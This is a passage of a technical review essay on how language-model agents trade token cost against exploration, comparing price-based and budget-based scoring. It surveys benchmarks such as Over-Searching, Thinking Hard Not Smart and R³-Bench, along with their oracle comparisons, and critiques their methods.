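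Wan and colleagues built CLEAR on this result. A small separate model reads each problem and estimates its threshold by predicting how long the solution will be. CLEAR then adjusts the price until the allocations add up to the budget. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in a balanced set of 500 mathematics problems, at four average budgets per problem. The oracle is a reference policy that is given the true length of each solution, which the other policies lack.

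| How the software divides the tokens | 256 tokens | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 3.0 | 12.4 | 17.4 | 21.6 |
| In proportion to predicted length | 0.6 | 4.6 | 18.8 | 22.8 |
| Dropping the harder half when tokens are scarce | 11.0 | 17.0 | 18.8 | 22.8 |
| Shortest predicted problems first | 14.2 | 15.6 | 18.8 | 22.8 |
| CLEAR | 14.6 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 22.8 |
| Oracle | 19.0 | 21.6 | 23.6 | 26.0 |

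At the smallest budget, CLEAR solved nearly five times as many problems as splitting the tokens equally did. Most of this gain came from abandoning long problems, and giving tokens to the shortest problems first did almost as well. The price formula added little beyond that, and at 512 tokens the crude rule of dropping the harder half beat it. From 1,024 tokens up, where few problems need abandoning, all four methods that use the predictions tied. The model that solved the problems did not decide how many tokens to spend on them in any of these conditions.

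### When a price can replace a budget

Reward charging and token charging are equivalent if every search uses a known, fixed number of tokens and every token lowers the score by a known, fixed amount. At a deduction of 0.0001 per token, a search that adds 2,700 tokens lowers the score by 0.27. The agent should make the same choices as it would under a direct deduction of 0.27 per search. No single per-token deduction can reproduce a discount, because the amount a discount removes from the score depends on the agent's chance of success.

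A budget is harder to replace with a price, even when all the costs are known. In the twenty-question example, the questions look alike to the agent, so it should search for all twenty if the price per token is below 0.00013 and for none if it is higher. At exactly 0.00013, every number of searches is equally good, so no price makes eight searches better than every other number.

This limitation has been known since the 1960s. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* calls the method "fail-safe", because any solution it finds is a true one, but warns that it won't find a solution to every problem. For yes-or-no choices, such as whether to search, *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution* shows that multipliers can reach an optimal solution only if it lies at a corner of the set of possible allocations. Searching for all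 twenty questions or for none of them is a corner, but searching for eight lies in between.

Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* when deciding how many answers a model should sample for each question before taking a majority vote. As they raised the price of a sample, the total number of samples fell in steps, so they hit a budget exactly by choosing at random between the allocations for two neighbouring prices. They also state that a price gives the exact optimum without randomness, which is wrong in general. If our agent searches for each question with probability 4/9, it averages 30,000 tokens and 7.65 correct answers. No fixed choice of searches within the budget averages more than 7.34. The random policy does better because it exceeds 30,000 tokens in about 57% of runs, which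 a hard cap would not allow.

In long-running tasks, fixed reward weights can fail to teach an agent the required behavior. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in another place between them. No fixed weighting of rewards for the three places guarantees that the agent will learn to do this. The paper's solution is to change the weights as the agent falls behind or gets ahead on each requirement, and to show the agent the current weights. Showing a model its remaining token balance gives it similar information, since it can become more careful as the tokens run down.

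### Where the two charges come apart

The most important difference is that token charging also covers the agent's thinking about whether to explore. Suppose our agent deliberates for 500 tokens on each of the twenty questions to decide which ones to search for, using 10,000 tokens and leaving enough for only five searches. If deliberating doesn't improve its selection, it will average 15 × 0.226 + 5 × 0.578 = 6.28 correct answers, about one fewer than if it had picked eight questions at random. To make up the loss, deliberating must raise the average gain per search from 0.352 to at least 0.563.

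That target is demanding because, if a search always gives a 57.8% chance of being right, the agent would have to find five questions that it had no more than about a 1.5% chance of answering from memory. Shorter deliberation would not require giving up a search. Eight searches leave 2,400 tokens, too few for a ninth, so the agent could think for up to 120 tokens per question. If the score were instead reduced for each search, none of this deliberation would count against it.

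An agent facing a deduction also knows before it searches how much the search will lower its score, but it may not know how many tokens the search will use. If each token lowers the score by a fixed amount, an agent maximizing its average score can plan using the average number of tokens. Under a hard cap, the spread matters too. Suppose the agent has one question and 3,200 tokens left, and searching leads it to use either 2,000 or 4,000 tokens, with equal probability. The average is 3,000, but half the time the run ends without an answer. The expected reward from searching is therefore 0.289, compared with 0.578 if it always used 3,000 tokens, and is not much more than the 0.226 from answering directly.

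A cap does nothing to discourage needless searching until the model reaches it, whereas a deduction applies from the first search. Zhai and colleagues tested caps on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that their model already answered correctly about 95% of the time. With no limit, the best allocation used only 1.77 samples per question, so caps of two and three samples changed nothing.

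For the same reason, methods with equal caps may have very different running costs. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and a cap of 4,000 tokens, BOSS averaged 60.5% across four benchmarks and used 3,947 tokens on average. Adaptive-Consistency, which stops sampling once its answers agree, averaged 58.6% under the same cap. When Chang and colleagues compared the two at about 2,500 tokens of actual use, Adaptive-Consistency was ahead by 0.2 points. The comparison under the cap shows which method makes better use of a full allowance, but an operator who pays by the token may care more about the comparison at equal use.

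Finally, a deduction is already in units of reward, while tokens have no exchange rate with reward unless someone sets one. The shadow price doesn't provide a fixed rate, because it depends on what the designer chooses to maximise. In *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (2026), for instance, it is the gain per token in the logarithm of a whole team's reliability. It also depends on the agent. If our agent's memory were right half the time, a search would gain only 0.078, and the shadow price of the same 30,000 tokens would fall from 0.00013 to 0.00003. Two models under the same cap can therefore have shadow prices that differ by a factor of several.

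To charge both models the same price, the evaluator must decide what a correct answer is worth. At GPT-5.4 mini's output price of $4.50 per million tokens, the extra 2,700 tokens for a search would cost at most about 1.2 cents. A search that gains 0.352 of a correct answer pays for itself if a correct answer is worth more than about 3.5 cents.

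## Testing whether a model weighs token cost without being paid to

Most evaluations score only the answer, so an answer gets the same score whether a search added 2,700 tokens or none. A model weighs token cost if it still adjusts its token use to the expected benefit. A single short run can't show this, because the model might have stopped out of good judgement, out of habit or because it couldn't think of anything else to try. Researchers have to change the circumstances and see whether token use changes too.

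### What a model that weighs cost should do

A model that weighs cost should behave in at least three ways:

- It should spend less when the stated price of a token or a search rises.
- It should spend more when a correct answer becomes more valuable.
- It should stop when more information cannot change its answer.

*SearchHorizonBench* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026), a benchmark that measures how much an answer improves with further searching, sets the price of tokens at c/v, where c is the cost of a thousand tokens in money and v is the value of one more correct answer. If both rise tenfold, the ratio stays the same and so should the model's behaviour. Raising both together is a useful check on any test of price, because it would reveal a model that uses fewer tokens whenever a prompt mentions a large sum.

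Passing these tests when the prompt mentions cost shows only that the model can respond to cost. Telling a model that each search costs $50 works much like telling it to search less, and developers train models to follow instructions. To find out whether a model tends to economise on its own, researchers have to repeat the tests without mentioning cost.

Even then, the best test questions are those where a search would raise the expected score only slightly. Suppose the agent that must date a film can search once, and the page it finds is right nine times in ten. If its memory gives 1994 a probability of 0.88, searching raises its expected score from 0.88 to 0.9. An ideal agent that ignores cost would search for that small gain, while one that weighs cost might decline. If its memory gives 1994 a probability of 0.95, searching doesn't raise its expected score. Searching is then evidence against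 internalisation, but declining is only weak evidence for it, because an agent that ignores cost has no reason to search either.

### Responses to stated prices and budgets

*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how models respond to the price of a search. Models were asked to write a paragraph about each of 500 people, places, products and other entities taken from real ChatGPT conversations, with a web search available for each. The prompt gave a total budget of $10,000, a price per search that varied from $0 to $10,000, and the number of questions answered and searches made so far. Models could keep requesting searches after the money ran out, so the number of searches reflects their own decisions.

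One version of the prompt also included the number of searches the budget still allowed. With this number, most models searched less as the price rose, but they still exceeded the budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed closest to it, followed by GPT-OSS-120B. Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 3.1 changed their searching only slightly in response to the price. Gemma 3 27B and another version of Qwen3-30B often overspent even at prices above $50, where the budget covers fewer than 200 searches. Without the number, all the models failed to control their searching.

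A model can work out the missing figure with one multiplication, one subtraction and one division. A model that weighed the price itself would have had a reason to hold back even without seeing that figure, so the models were probably responding mainly to a displayed allowance. But Wu and colleagues also limited replies to 512 tokens, and some of the models don't reason before acting, so the arithmetic may have been part of the difficulty.

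To use a budget well, a model should not only search less but also keep the searches that help most. Wu and colleagues compared the models' choices with a ranking of searches by actual benefit and found weak agreement. Three models sometimes picked the most useful search when the budget allowed very few, but their choices got worse as the budget grew.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, limited tool calls instead of pricing them. Their agents could search the web and open pages, and each tool had its own limit. The table gives averages per question for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. The cost covers tokens and tool calls.

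| Agent | Limit per tool | Searches | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | 7.87 | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| Standard | 30 | 13.77 | 10.5% | 8.0 cents |
| Standard | 100 | 14.24 | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
| With a visible balance | 10 | 8.48 | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |

Raising the limit from 30 to 100 added only about half a search per question. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a lack of "budget awareness", but the standard agent saw no running count, so it had little information about its budget. They also report that only 0.8% of the questions needed more than 50 calls. The result shows that the agent stopped for reasons unrelated to its limit, but not how it would respond to a price.

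The visible balance, which Liu and colleagues call Budget Tracker, reports the used and remaining calls after each tool response. They highlight that an agent with the tracker and a limit of 10 matched the standard agent with a limit of 100 while making 40.4% fewer searches at 31.3% lower cost. Most of that saving came from the lower limit. When both agents had a limit of 10, the one with the tracker made 8% more searches at 31% higher cost, and its accuracy was 2.5 percentage points higher. The tracker therefore helped the agent use its allowance rather than economise. It also includes advice on using tools at different budget levels and an instruction to make the best use of what is available, so the effect doesn't come from the numbers alone.

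BATS, the fuller system in the same paper, plans its research as a tree of subtasks and checks each proposed answer against the clues in the question. It then accepts the answer, continues or tries another approach, depending on the result and the remaining budget. A run ends when the budget for one of the tools runs out, and a language model then picks the best of the verified answers. The aim is the highest accuracy within the limit, so unused calls have no value. Liu and colleagues limited calls rather than tokens partly because they consider it impractical to set an accurate token budget in advance for a task with many steps.

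An older paper, *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024), limited tokens directly and found that tightening a budget can increase token use. On a simple arithmetic problem, GPT-4o-mini used 258 tokens when told only to think step by step, 86 when told to use fewer than 50, and 157 when told to use fewer than 10. The paper reports the same rebound on college-level mathematics problems and attributes it to the model abandoning a limit it cannot meet and going back to longer reasoning. A model trying to save tokens would not use more of them under a tighter limit unless it had given up on meeting that limit.

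None of these experiments varied the stakes. Every entity counted equally in Wu and colleagues' test, and every question counted equally in the other two. Experiments in which several problems share a budget vary the stakes by giving the problems different point values.

### Searching when it cannot help

A test of whether a model stops searching when it should doesn't need to state a penalty for using tokens, because a search that can't improve the answer is wasteful under any penalty, however small. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions are about the future, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, while others rest on a false premise or leave out essential information. A model answers these correctly by declining to give a definite answer.

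Across nine models, access to search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered the rate of correct refusals on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. It also doubled the weighted token use per correct response, which counts generated tokens in full, input tokens at a quarter and each search as 500 tokens. When Xie and colleagues let o4-mini make up to 19 searches, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven, while its weighted token use kept rising.

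This is good evidence of waste on average, but searching on an unanswerable question isn't always a mistake. The model may not know that the question has no answer, and a search can find a page that says so. Xie and colleagues found that models declined more often when the retrieved text contained evidence that the question was unanswerable. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison, between questions that models answer correctly from memory at least 98.5% of the time and questions beyond their memory. Two of the models, Haiku and Mistral, searched more often on the questions beyond their memory but still left many of them unsearched, so their searching was only loosely related to need.

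Wu and colleagues' calculator tests come closest to the informative case, in which a tool helps only slightly. GPT-5.5 multiplied short lists of numbers correctly 99% of the time unaided and 100% of the time with a calculator. If it ignored the tokens a call uses, it should have used the calculator every time, and if it gave them much weight, it should almost never have done so. It used the calculator on 66% of the problems, which fits neither pattern. Using the calculator may also have saved tokens compared with writing out long multiplication.

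These tests did not mention cost, but Wu and colleagues' instructions did tell models to use a tool only when they needed outside information, and not when they already knew the answer. Gemma still searched for 92% of the entities. Mistral, given the same kind of instruction, searched for none, although searching every time would have raised its score from 0.70 to 0.83.

### Longer reasoning on harder problems

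*Are More Tokens Rational?*, by Hu and colleagues, makes the strongest claim that models weigh cost unprompted. It tests whether models adapt their reasoning when neither the prompt nor the score includes a cost. In each of 3,000 problems, the model sees 3 to 16 on-off variables and the outcomes of several trials, and must find the two variables that determine the outcome. It can test one pair at a time against all the trials, or go through the trials one at a time and eliminate every pair that doesn't fit.

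Versions of DeepSeek and Qwen mostly tested pairs when there were few variables and shifted towards elimination as the number grew. They shifted less often, or hardly at all, when the outcome depended on whether the two variables differed, a rule that makes elimination slower. Response length in characters rose with the number of variables and the number of trials. Hu and colleagues conclude that weighing effort against benefit emerges from extended reasoning, without any reward for saving effort.

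The results show that the models adapt to the problem, but a model that ignored token use could produce the same pattern, because checking more variables against more trials takes more text. The change of strategy would be better evidence that the models weigh token use if elimination saved tokens, but Hu and colleagues describe the two strategies as similar in worst-case computation and attribute the difference to demands on working memory. They also did not vary the price of tokens or the stakes. A stronger test would offer a slightly less accurate method that uses fewer tokens and record when the model chooses it.

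### Thrift or lack of curiosity

An agent that explores little may be economising or may be bad at exploring, and low token use alone doesn't show which. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) removed the usual reasons to economise. They placed agents in three text-based worlds, involving household chores, science experiments and crafting. Each agent had up to 100 steps and no task except to gather as much useful information as possible. They then measured how many of the important places, objects and possible actions each agent discovered.

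| Model | Average share discovered | Steps taken in the science world | Share discovered there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | 63.4 | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training on tasks | 12.6% | 7.4 | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | 97.5 | 33.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | 50.8 | 38.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | 97.8 | 89.3% |

Llama and Claude took almost the same number of steps in the science world, but Claude discovered more than twice as much. Llama used nearly its whole allowance, so its poor coverage can't be the result of trying to save steps. Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, stopped after about seven steps once it had been trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only task completion, and it found more per step than before. This would count as an improvement on a measure of efficiency, even though the agent had been asked to explore and had more than 90% of its steps left.

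An agent that explores badly may be right to stop early. Ye and colleagues gave each explorer's notes to the same small model, Qwen3-4B, before it attempted tasks. Claude's notes raised Qwen's success rate by 8.6 percentage points on average, while Llama's lowered it by 1.7. The value of exploring depends on what the agent finds and how well it can use those findings, so an evaluator can't assume that more exploration would have helped.

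Other experiments with fixed budgets also found that models explored poorly even though they saved nothing by doing so. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), models searching for the highest point of a hidden landscape often settled near a local peak and used most of their remaining queries around it. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a fixed number of noisy laboratory measurements in a simulation. Three used most of them to re-test promising candidates, while one trusted single readings too readily. The models that re-tested too much had run short of new candidates to try, and a list of untried ones reduced the repetition.

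Counting wasted steps separately from total steps helps tell these cases apart. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) do this in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, using a grid map where the agent has to find locations and visit them in the right order. At each step, they list the places worth heading for, such as unvisited squares or a known location that is ready to use. A move is an error if it brings the agent no closer to any of them, or if it adds to a pattern of loops and repeated visits without progress. This method requires no assumption about the agent's strategy.

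Across 13 models, the logarithm of the exploration error rate accounted for about 95% of the variation in success, while errors in using what the agent had already found accounted for less than 1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both had perfect success rates, but in the second half of a run, Gemini kept passing through unvisited squares on its way to a goal, while Claude tended to return by known paths. In Park and colleagues' example, the two routes are equally long, so Claude's preference for known paths saved no steps.

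The measure identifies clumsy exploration, but a low error rate doesn't show that an agent is trying to save tokens. One test is to tell the agent that exploration is free and see whether it explores more. Park and colleagues tried a related change, adding one sentence that told GPT-4.1 to prioritise exploration. Its success rate rose from 63% to 80%, so it could explore better than it did by default, but the result doesn't show why it hadn't. Poor record-keeping also limited its performance, because giving GPT-4.1 an organised record of the map and tasks raised its success rate to 92.6%.

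*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general way to separate a preference from an inability. It measures how a model trades off two goals, such as efficiency and equality, and also reports how consistent the model's choices are and how well it performs when given a single clear goal. A similar test for token costs would first check that a model can find the best policy when the prompt states the cost and the score includes it. The model's behaviour without a stated cost would tell us much about its inclinations only if it passed this check. Ding and colleagues' retrieval task could serve as the check, since each retrieval reduced the score.

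### Trained habits and effort settings

Training can make a model's answers long or short without teaching it to weigh the cost of each token. Han and colleagues suggest that people who rate answers during training prefer detailed ones, so models learn to write at length. Xie and colleagues say that reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer encourages longer reasoning. Training that penalises length would have the opposite effect. In each case, the average number of tokens reflects what the developer rewarded. A better sign that a model weighs token cost is that it uses more tokens where they bring a larger benefit.

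Han and colleagues also show that much of a model's usual answer length may be unnecessary. They had a model estimate the tokens each problem needed, then put that estimate in the prompt as a limit. Average token use fell by 67%, while accuracy fell by less than 3%. When tokens are cheap, though, even a small loss of accuracy can outweigh the saving.

Providers also let users choose how much effort a model puts into reasoning. Xie and colleagues ran o4-mini at its low, medium and high settings. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 60.4%, 60.3% and 60.0%, but the number of token-equivalents per correct response rose from 517 to 1,003 and then 1,492. When an evaluator compares two models at their default settings, a difference in token use may come from the providers' choice of defaults. Comparing questions within one setting avoids this problem.

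### Whether a model should economise unasked

One could object that a model told nothing about token cost is right to use tokens freely. If the score depends only on the answer and searching carries no penalty, even a tiny chance of improving the answer justifies another search. On this view, an evaluator who leaves out the cost and then criticises the model's token use has changed the rules after the test.

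The reply is that the user pays for the tokens and waits for the answer, whether or not the score reflects the cost and the delay. A model used outside the evaluation will rarely receive a formula for its costs, so its behaviour without one matters. I find this a convincing reason to run the test, but it doesn't establish how many tokens the model should use.

 

How much a model should search depends on what a correct answer is worth relative to the price of tokens, which the model may not know. In one of Ning and colleagues' test sets, allowing search raised the success rate from 69.38% to 73.56%, while average token use rose from 1,069 to 6,829. At their example price of $1 per million tokens, the extra tokens cost about 0.6 cents per question, so searching is worthwhile on average if a correct answer is worth more than about 14 cents. A model that always searches would therefore suit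 a user who values a correct answer at 20 cents but waste money for one who values it at 10 cents, and the model may be unable to tell from the question which user is asking.

A fair test without a stated token price should therefore not treat one level of token use as correct. It can still penalise searches that could not have changed the answer and check whether the model searches more on questions where searching helps more. Even that comparison assumes that the model can tell which questions those are. On a larger set of 1,632 questions, Ning and colleagues found that the benefit of searching varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21.4 percentage points. A language model's raw forecasts of the benefit, made with reasoning switched off, were less accurate than assuming the same average benefit for every question. Statistical corrections based on past results explained less than 2%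 of the variation. A model that searches equally often on every question may therefore be unable to estimate the benefit, even if it would otherwise take token use into account.

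## Shared token budgets across several problems

With a shared budget, an evaluator doesn't need to know what a correct answer is worth to the user. The model gets several problems, each with a set number of points, and one token allowance for all of them. A correct answer earns full points however many tokens the model used to reach it, but the model could have used those tokens to earn points on the other problems.

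Suppose a model has 6,000 tokens for three questions. One needs 5,000 tokens and is worth 10 points, while the other two each need 2,500 tokens and are worth 6 points. A model that starts with the 10-point question earns 10 points and has too few tokens left for either of the others. If it skipped that question and answered the other two, it would earn 12 points.

Choosing the best set of questions is a knapsack problem, in which someone packs items of different values and weights into a bag of limited capacity. Taking the questions with the most points per token first works here, but not always. If a single 4-point question that needs 1,500 tokens replaced the two 6-point questions, it would come first and leave too few tokens for the 10-point question.

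A shared budget gives the model a reason to save tokens, because its total score depends on how it uses them. Doing well is therefore weaker evidence that the model has internalised the cost of exploration than saving tokens without a budget would be. Doing badly is more serious than failing to save tokens without a budget, because the model's own choices have lowered its score.

### An exam with one reasoning budget

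Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with 50 exams of each length. The prompt listed every question with its point value and stated the token budget, which did not increase with the number of questions. The model reasoned in one continuous stretch and could skip questions or return to them. The software cut off the reasoning when it reached the budget, and the model then gave its answers in a separate step that didn't count toward the budget. The model was not shown how many tokens it had left, so it had to estimate.

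The researchers tested five open-weight models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and two larger models, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. They reused the same questions in different orders and with different point values. In one version, every question was worth 10 points; in others, the values were random, rose with difficulty or fell with difficulty.

Fan and colleagues estimated how many tokens each question received by splitting the reasoning at the question labels and assigning the text after each label to that question. This method is approximate, and dividing a trace into exploration and thinking is even harder. They counted a question as seriously attempted if it received at least 200 tokens or came up in at least two separate stretches of the reasoning. Coverage is the share of questions that the model seriously attempted.

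| | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of tokens with position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Correlation of solving order with position | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Correlation of tokens with difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Correlation of tokens with points | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Coverage, open-weight models | 80% | 61% | 40% |

The models mostly worked in the order of the exam, and later questions got fewer tokens. The first row adds little to the second, because a model that works in order and runs out of tokens will leave more questions untouched at the end of a longer exam. Working in order isn't a mistake if every question carries the same points and the model can't tell which ones are easy. Falling coverage isn't necessarily a mistake either, since a good agent would skip most of a long exam if its budget covered only a few questions.

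The correlation with points is stronger evidence of a failure, because the model hardly favored questions worth more points. The points were random in that test and printed next to each question, so the model didn't have to estimate anything to prefer a 14-point question to a 2-point one.

However, results in an appendix suggest that points had some effect on the order in which the models solved questions. When the hardest questions came first, all five open-weight models followed the printed order less closely if those questions carried the fewest points than if all questions carried equal points. The two versions differed only in points. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between solving order and position fell from 0.26 to −0.25, so it tended to start with the later questions, which were easier and carried more points. Points may affect solving order mainly when the valuable questions are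 also the easy ones.

The larger models did worse on this test. When easy questions carried most of the points, the two DeepSeek-V4 models scored an average of 16 to 19 percentage points lower with the hard questions first than with them last. The average scores of the open-weight models changed by less than 3 points in either direction.

### Choosing the right questions

Fan and colleagues also asked whether the models attempted the questions that offered the most points per token. They had each model answer each question separately, with up to 40,960 tokens, and divided the points it earned by the tokens it used. Wrong answers counted as zero. In 10-question exams with random point values, the questions that the models seriously attempted overlapped 59% with the best ones by this measure, as expected by chance, and 76% with the earliest questions in the exam.

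The 200-token threshold may bias this comparison. A question solved in 150 tokens offers many points per token, but it doesn't count as seriously attempted unless the model returns to it. This could help explain why the overlap was 47%, slightly below the 53% expected by chance, when all questions carried the same points.

The models also used 32% of their tokens on questions they had answered wrongly when working alone. One wrong answer doesn't show that a model can't solve a question, and the model had no record of that attempt. The share ranged from 18% for DeepSeek-V4 Pro to 51% for the smallest model, as one would expect if weaker models simply fail more questions.

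Advising the open-weight models to plan their token use wisely, given that questions differ in difficulty and in the reasoning they need, raised their coverage of 20-question exams from 40% to 54%. The advice did not change which questions they favoured. The correlation between tokens and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08, and solving order still followed position. A hint that the model could skip questions raised coverage to 45%, while a hint about rechecking answers slightly lowered it. Every version of the prompt also included the instruction "Think through each question carefully to maximize your total score", which may have encouraged the models to take the questions in turn.

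Fan and colleagues compared models dividing a shared budget themselves with the same models solving each question separately on an equal share. On average, the models scored 2.6 percentage points higher with the shared budget on 5-question exams, about the same on 10-question exams, and 5 points lower on 20-question exams, where all seven models did worse. Allocation may not explain the whole loss, because separate prompts also remove the distraction of the other questions.

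A repeat of the experiment used questions about the output of short Python functions. The exam had 20 questions and a budget of 3,000 tokens, enough for about three typical solutions of about 995 tokens each. Across the four models tested, the correlation between solving order and position was 0.99, and the correlation between tokens and points was about 0.02, even though choosing by points should have mattered a great deal with such a small budget.

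### Budgets scaled to each model

The same token budget constrains a model more if it reasons at length. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore scales the budget to each model. The model first works through contests of six problems without a budget, and its token use is averaged over the completed runs. In the scored contests, it gets 20% or 80% of that average. The benchmark has 50 contests each in mathematics, competitive programming and abstract reasoning. Each contest contains three problems that reference models answer briefly, two that they answer at medium length and one that they answer at length, all weighted equally.

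This scaling puts models under equal pressure but gives wordier models more tokens. At the 20% level in mathematics, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 19,161 tokens per contest and solved 2.34 problems on average, while Claude Opus 4.8 had 472 tokens and solved 3.78. The benchmark measures how well a model performs with fewer tokens than it normally uses, so a model that normally uses more than it needs has an easier target.

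Wang and colleagues ran Opus and GPT-5.5 with thinking switched off because they could not see those models' reasoning. For these two models, the budget also had to cover the written answers. At the 20% level, GPT-5.5 had 36 tokens for six abstract problems, so its score there depends heavily on how briefly it can write.

A second version of the benchmark gives the models a command line and limits actions instead of tokens. Running code or searching text with a command counts as an action, but thinking and reading a file do not. The models see how many actions they have used and how many remain.

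Wang and colleagues judged the models' choices against an oracle built from separate runs on single problems. They ran each problem five times at each budget of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% of the tokens the model usually uses for a whole contest. The oracle assigns one of these budgets, or nothing, to each of the six problems. It tries all 46,656 combinations and picks the one with the highest expected number of correct answers within the contest's budget. The table gives the number of problems solved per contest, averaged over the six main models and three subjects.

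| | Models, 20% budget | Oracle, 20% budget | Models, 80% budget | Oracle, 80% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tools, limited tokens | 1.72 | 2.93 | 2.97 | 4.07 |
| With tools, limited actions | 3.09 | 4.14 | 3.98 | 5.04 |

The oracle did strictly better in 71 of the 72 combinations of model, subject, budget and version. The exception was Opus in mathematics with tools at the 20% level, where the budget allowed only one action, so there was almost nothing to allocate.

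Without tools, accuracy fell from the first problem to the last for every model at both budgets, although the order was random. At the 20% level, the first problem took between 20.5% and 52.9% of the tokens, depending on the model. At the 80% level, it took between 16.9% and 23.5%, close to the equal share of 16.7%. The long prompt doesn't seem to be the main cause of the gap to the oracle. When two of the models had a large budget and saw all six problems but had to solve only one, their accuracy was on average only 1.1 percentage points lower than when they saw that problem alone.

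Wang and colleagues also compared the models with an equal split at the 80% level without tools. They write in the abstract that the equal split did better for three of the six models, but in the results section they list four: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2 and Opus. Both counts overstate how well the equal split did, because it was credited with solving a problem if any of the 25 single-problem runs succeeded within a sixth of the contest's budget. If each run had a one-in-ten chance of success, the problem would count as solved 93% of the time.

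### What an oracle can know

An oracle can outperform a model that has made no avoidable mistake. Suppose a model needs a fixed number of tokens to try a problem. It always solves half of all problems and never solves the other half, but it can't tell in advance which are which. Given six random problems and enough tokens to try four, it solves two on average. An oracle that knows which problems are solvable averages 2.88. The model scores 30% below the oracle even though it had no better choice. In R³-Bench without tools, the models scored 33% below the oracle on average. They probably did make mistakes, but we can't tell how many from the size of the gap.

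Luck also inflates the oracle's score, because Wang and colleagues use the same runs to choose its allocation and to score it. If a problem's true chance of success is 50% at each of two levels within the budget, the better of the two success rates observed over five runs per level averages 62%. They acknowledge the sampling error from having only five runs per level. They also point out that finer budget levels might reveal better allocations, which would mean the oracle's score is too low.

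Some of the published oracle scores don't fit the method as described. The smallest allocation is 5% of usual token use, so a 20% budget can cover at most four problems. But three of the oracle's average scores without tools at that budget are above four (4.02, 4.06 and 4.30). These scores must have come from a different calculation or contain an error.

Luck matters even more when the oracle is based on one run per problem. In *TRIAGE*, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026) have a model plan which of about 30 problems to attempt, in what order, and with how many tokens each, before it solves any of them. They compare this plan with an oracle based on which problems the model solved in a single earlier run and how many tokens it used. A random order scores 0 and the oracle scores 1. With a budget of half the tokens used in the earlier runs, plans from 30 model configurations averaged 0.10 when only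 the total budget was enforced, and −0.60 when the planned limit for each problem was enforced too.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 30 equally long problems, and enough tokens to attempt 15. No plan can be expected to solve more than 7.5, the same as a random order, so even a perfect planner would score 0 on this scale. The oracle averages 13.9 because it knows which attempts succeeded. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta state that one success doesn't mean a problem is always solvable, and that their oracle describes the recorded results, not every possible future run.

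The same difficulty arises in bandit problems with a limited budget. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (2013) compares a learner with the best policy that knows all the hidden information. *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks* (2018) shows that the best changing policy in hindsight is too strong a standard if payoffs can change arbitrarily, because over T rounds with a budget of B, that policy can beat any algorithm by a factor of at least T/B². One reason is that a learner may have to spend before it knows what situation it is in. *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints* (2025) gives an example with two cases that are identical for the first half of the game, when the learner must already decide how much of its budget to use. A model that begins a promising but difficult proof faces a similar choice.

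### Why models missed problems, and two attempts to help

Wang and colleagues had ten people read the contest records and label the main cause whenever a model missed a problem the oracle had chosen. With tools and a 20% budget, the most common cause for four of the six models was using the budget on other problems, which accounted for 42% to 95% of their misses. At 80%, the most common cause for four models was stopping after partial progress. Misses therefore remained even with a larger budget, and models sometimes gave up on problems they had solved alone. Only one person labelled each record, so there is no measure of how often two readers would have agreed.

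The readers also checked whether the models changed strategy in response to new evidence. With tools, four models did so in 38.5% to 63.4% of contests, while Hy-3 and GPT-5.5 never did. Readers had to support each recorded change with an exact quotation, which put GPT-5.5 at a disadvantage because its thinking was off.

Hy-3's results may have little to do with allocation. In mathematics at the 80% level, it solved 3.72 problems per contest without tools and only 1.56 with them, so it probably has trouble using the command line.

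Wang and colleagues tested allocation without the oracle by applying two scheduling rules to three models with tools, at the 20% level. The coverage rule required an agent to spend one action on every problem before spending a second on any of them. The second rule kept that requirement and, once every problem had received an action, let the agent check an unchanged answer only once more.

| Model and subject | No rule | Coverage rule | Coverage rule and checking limit |
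|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, mathematics | 4.48 | 4.56 | 4.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, programming | 2.60 | 4.10 | 3.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, abstract reasoning | 4.36 | 4.32 | 4.72 |
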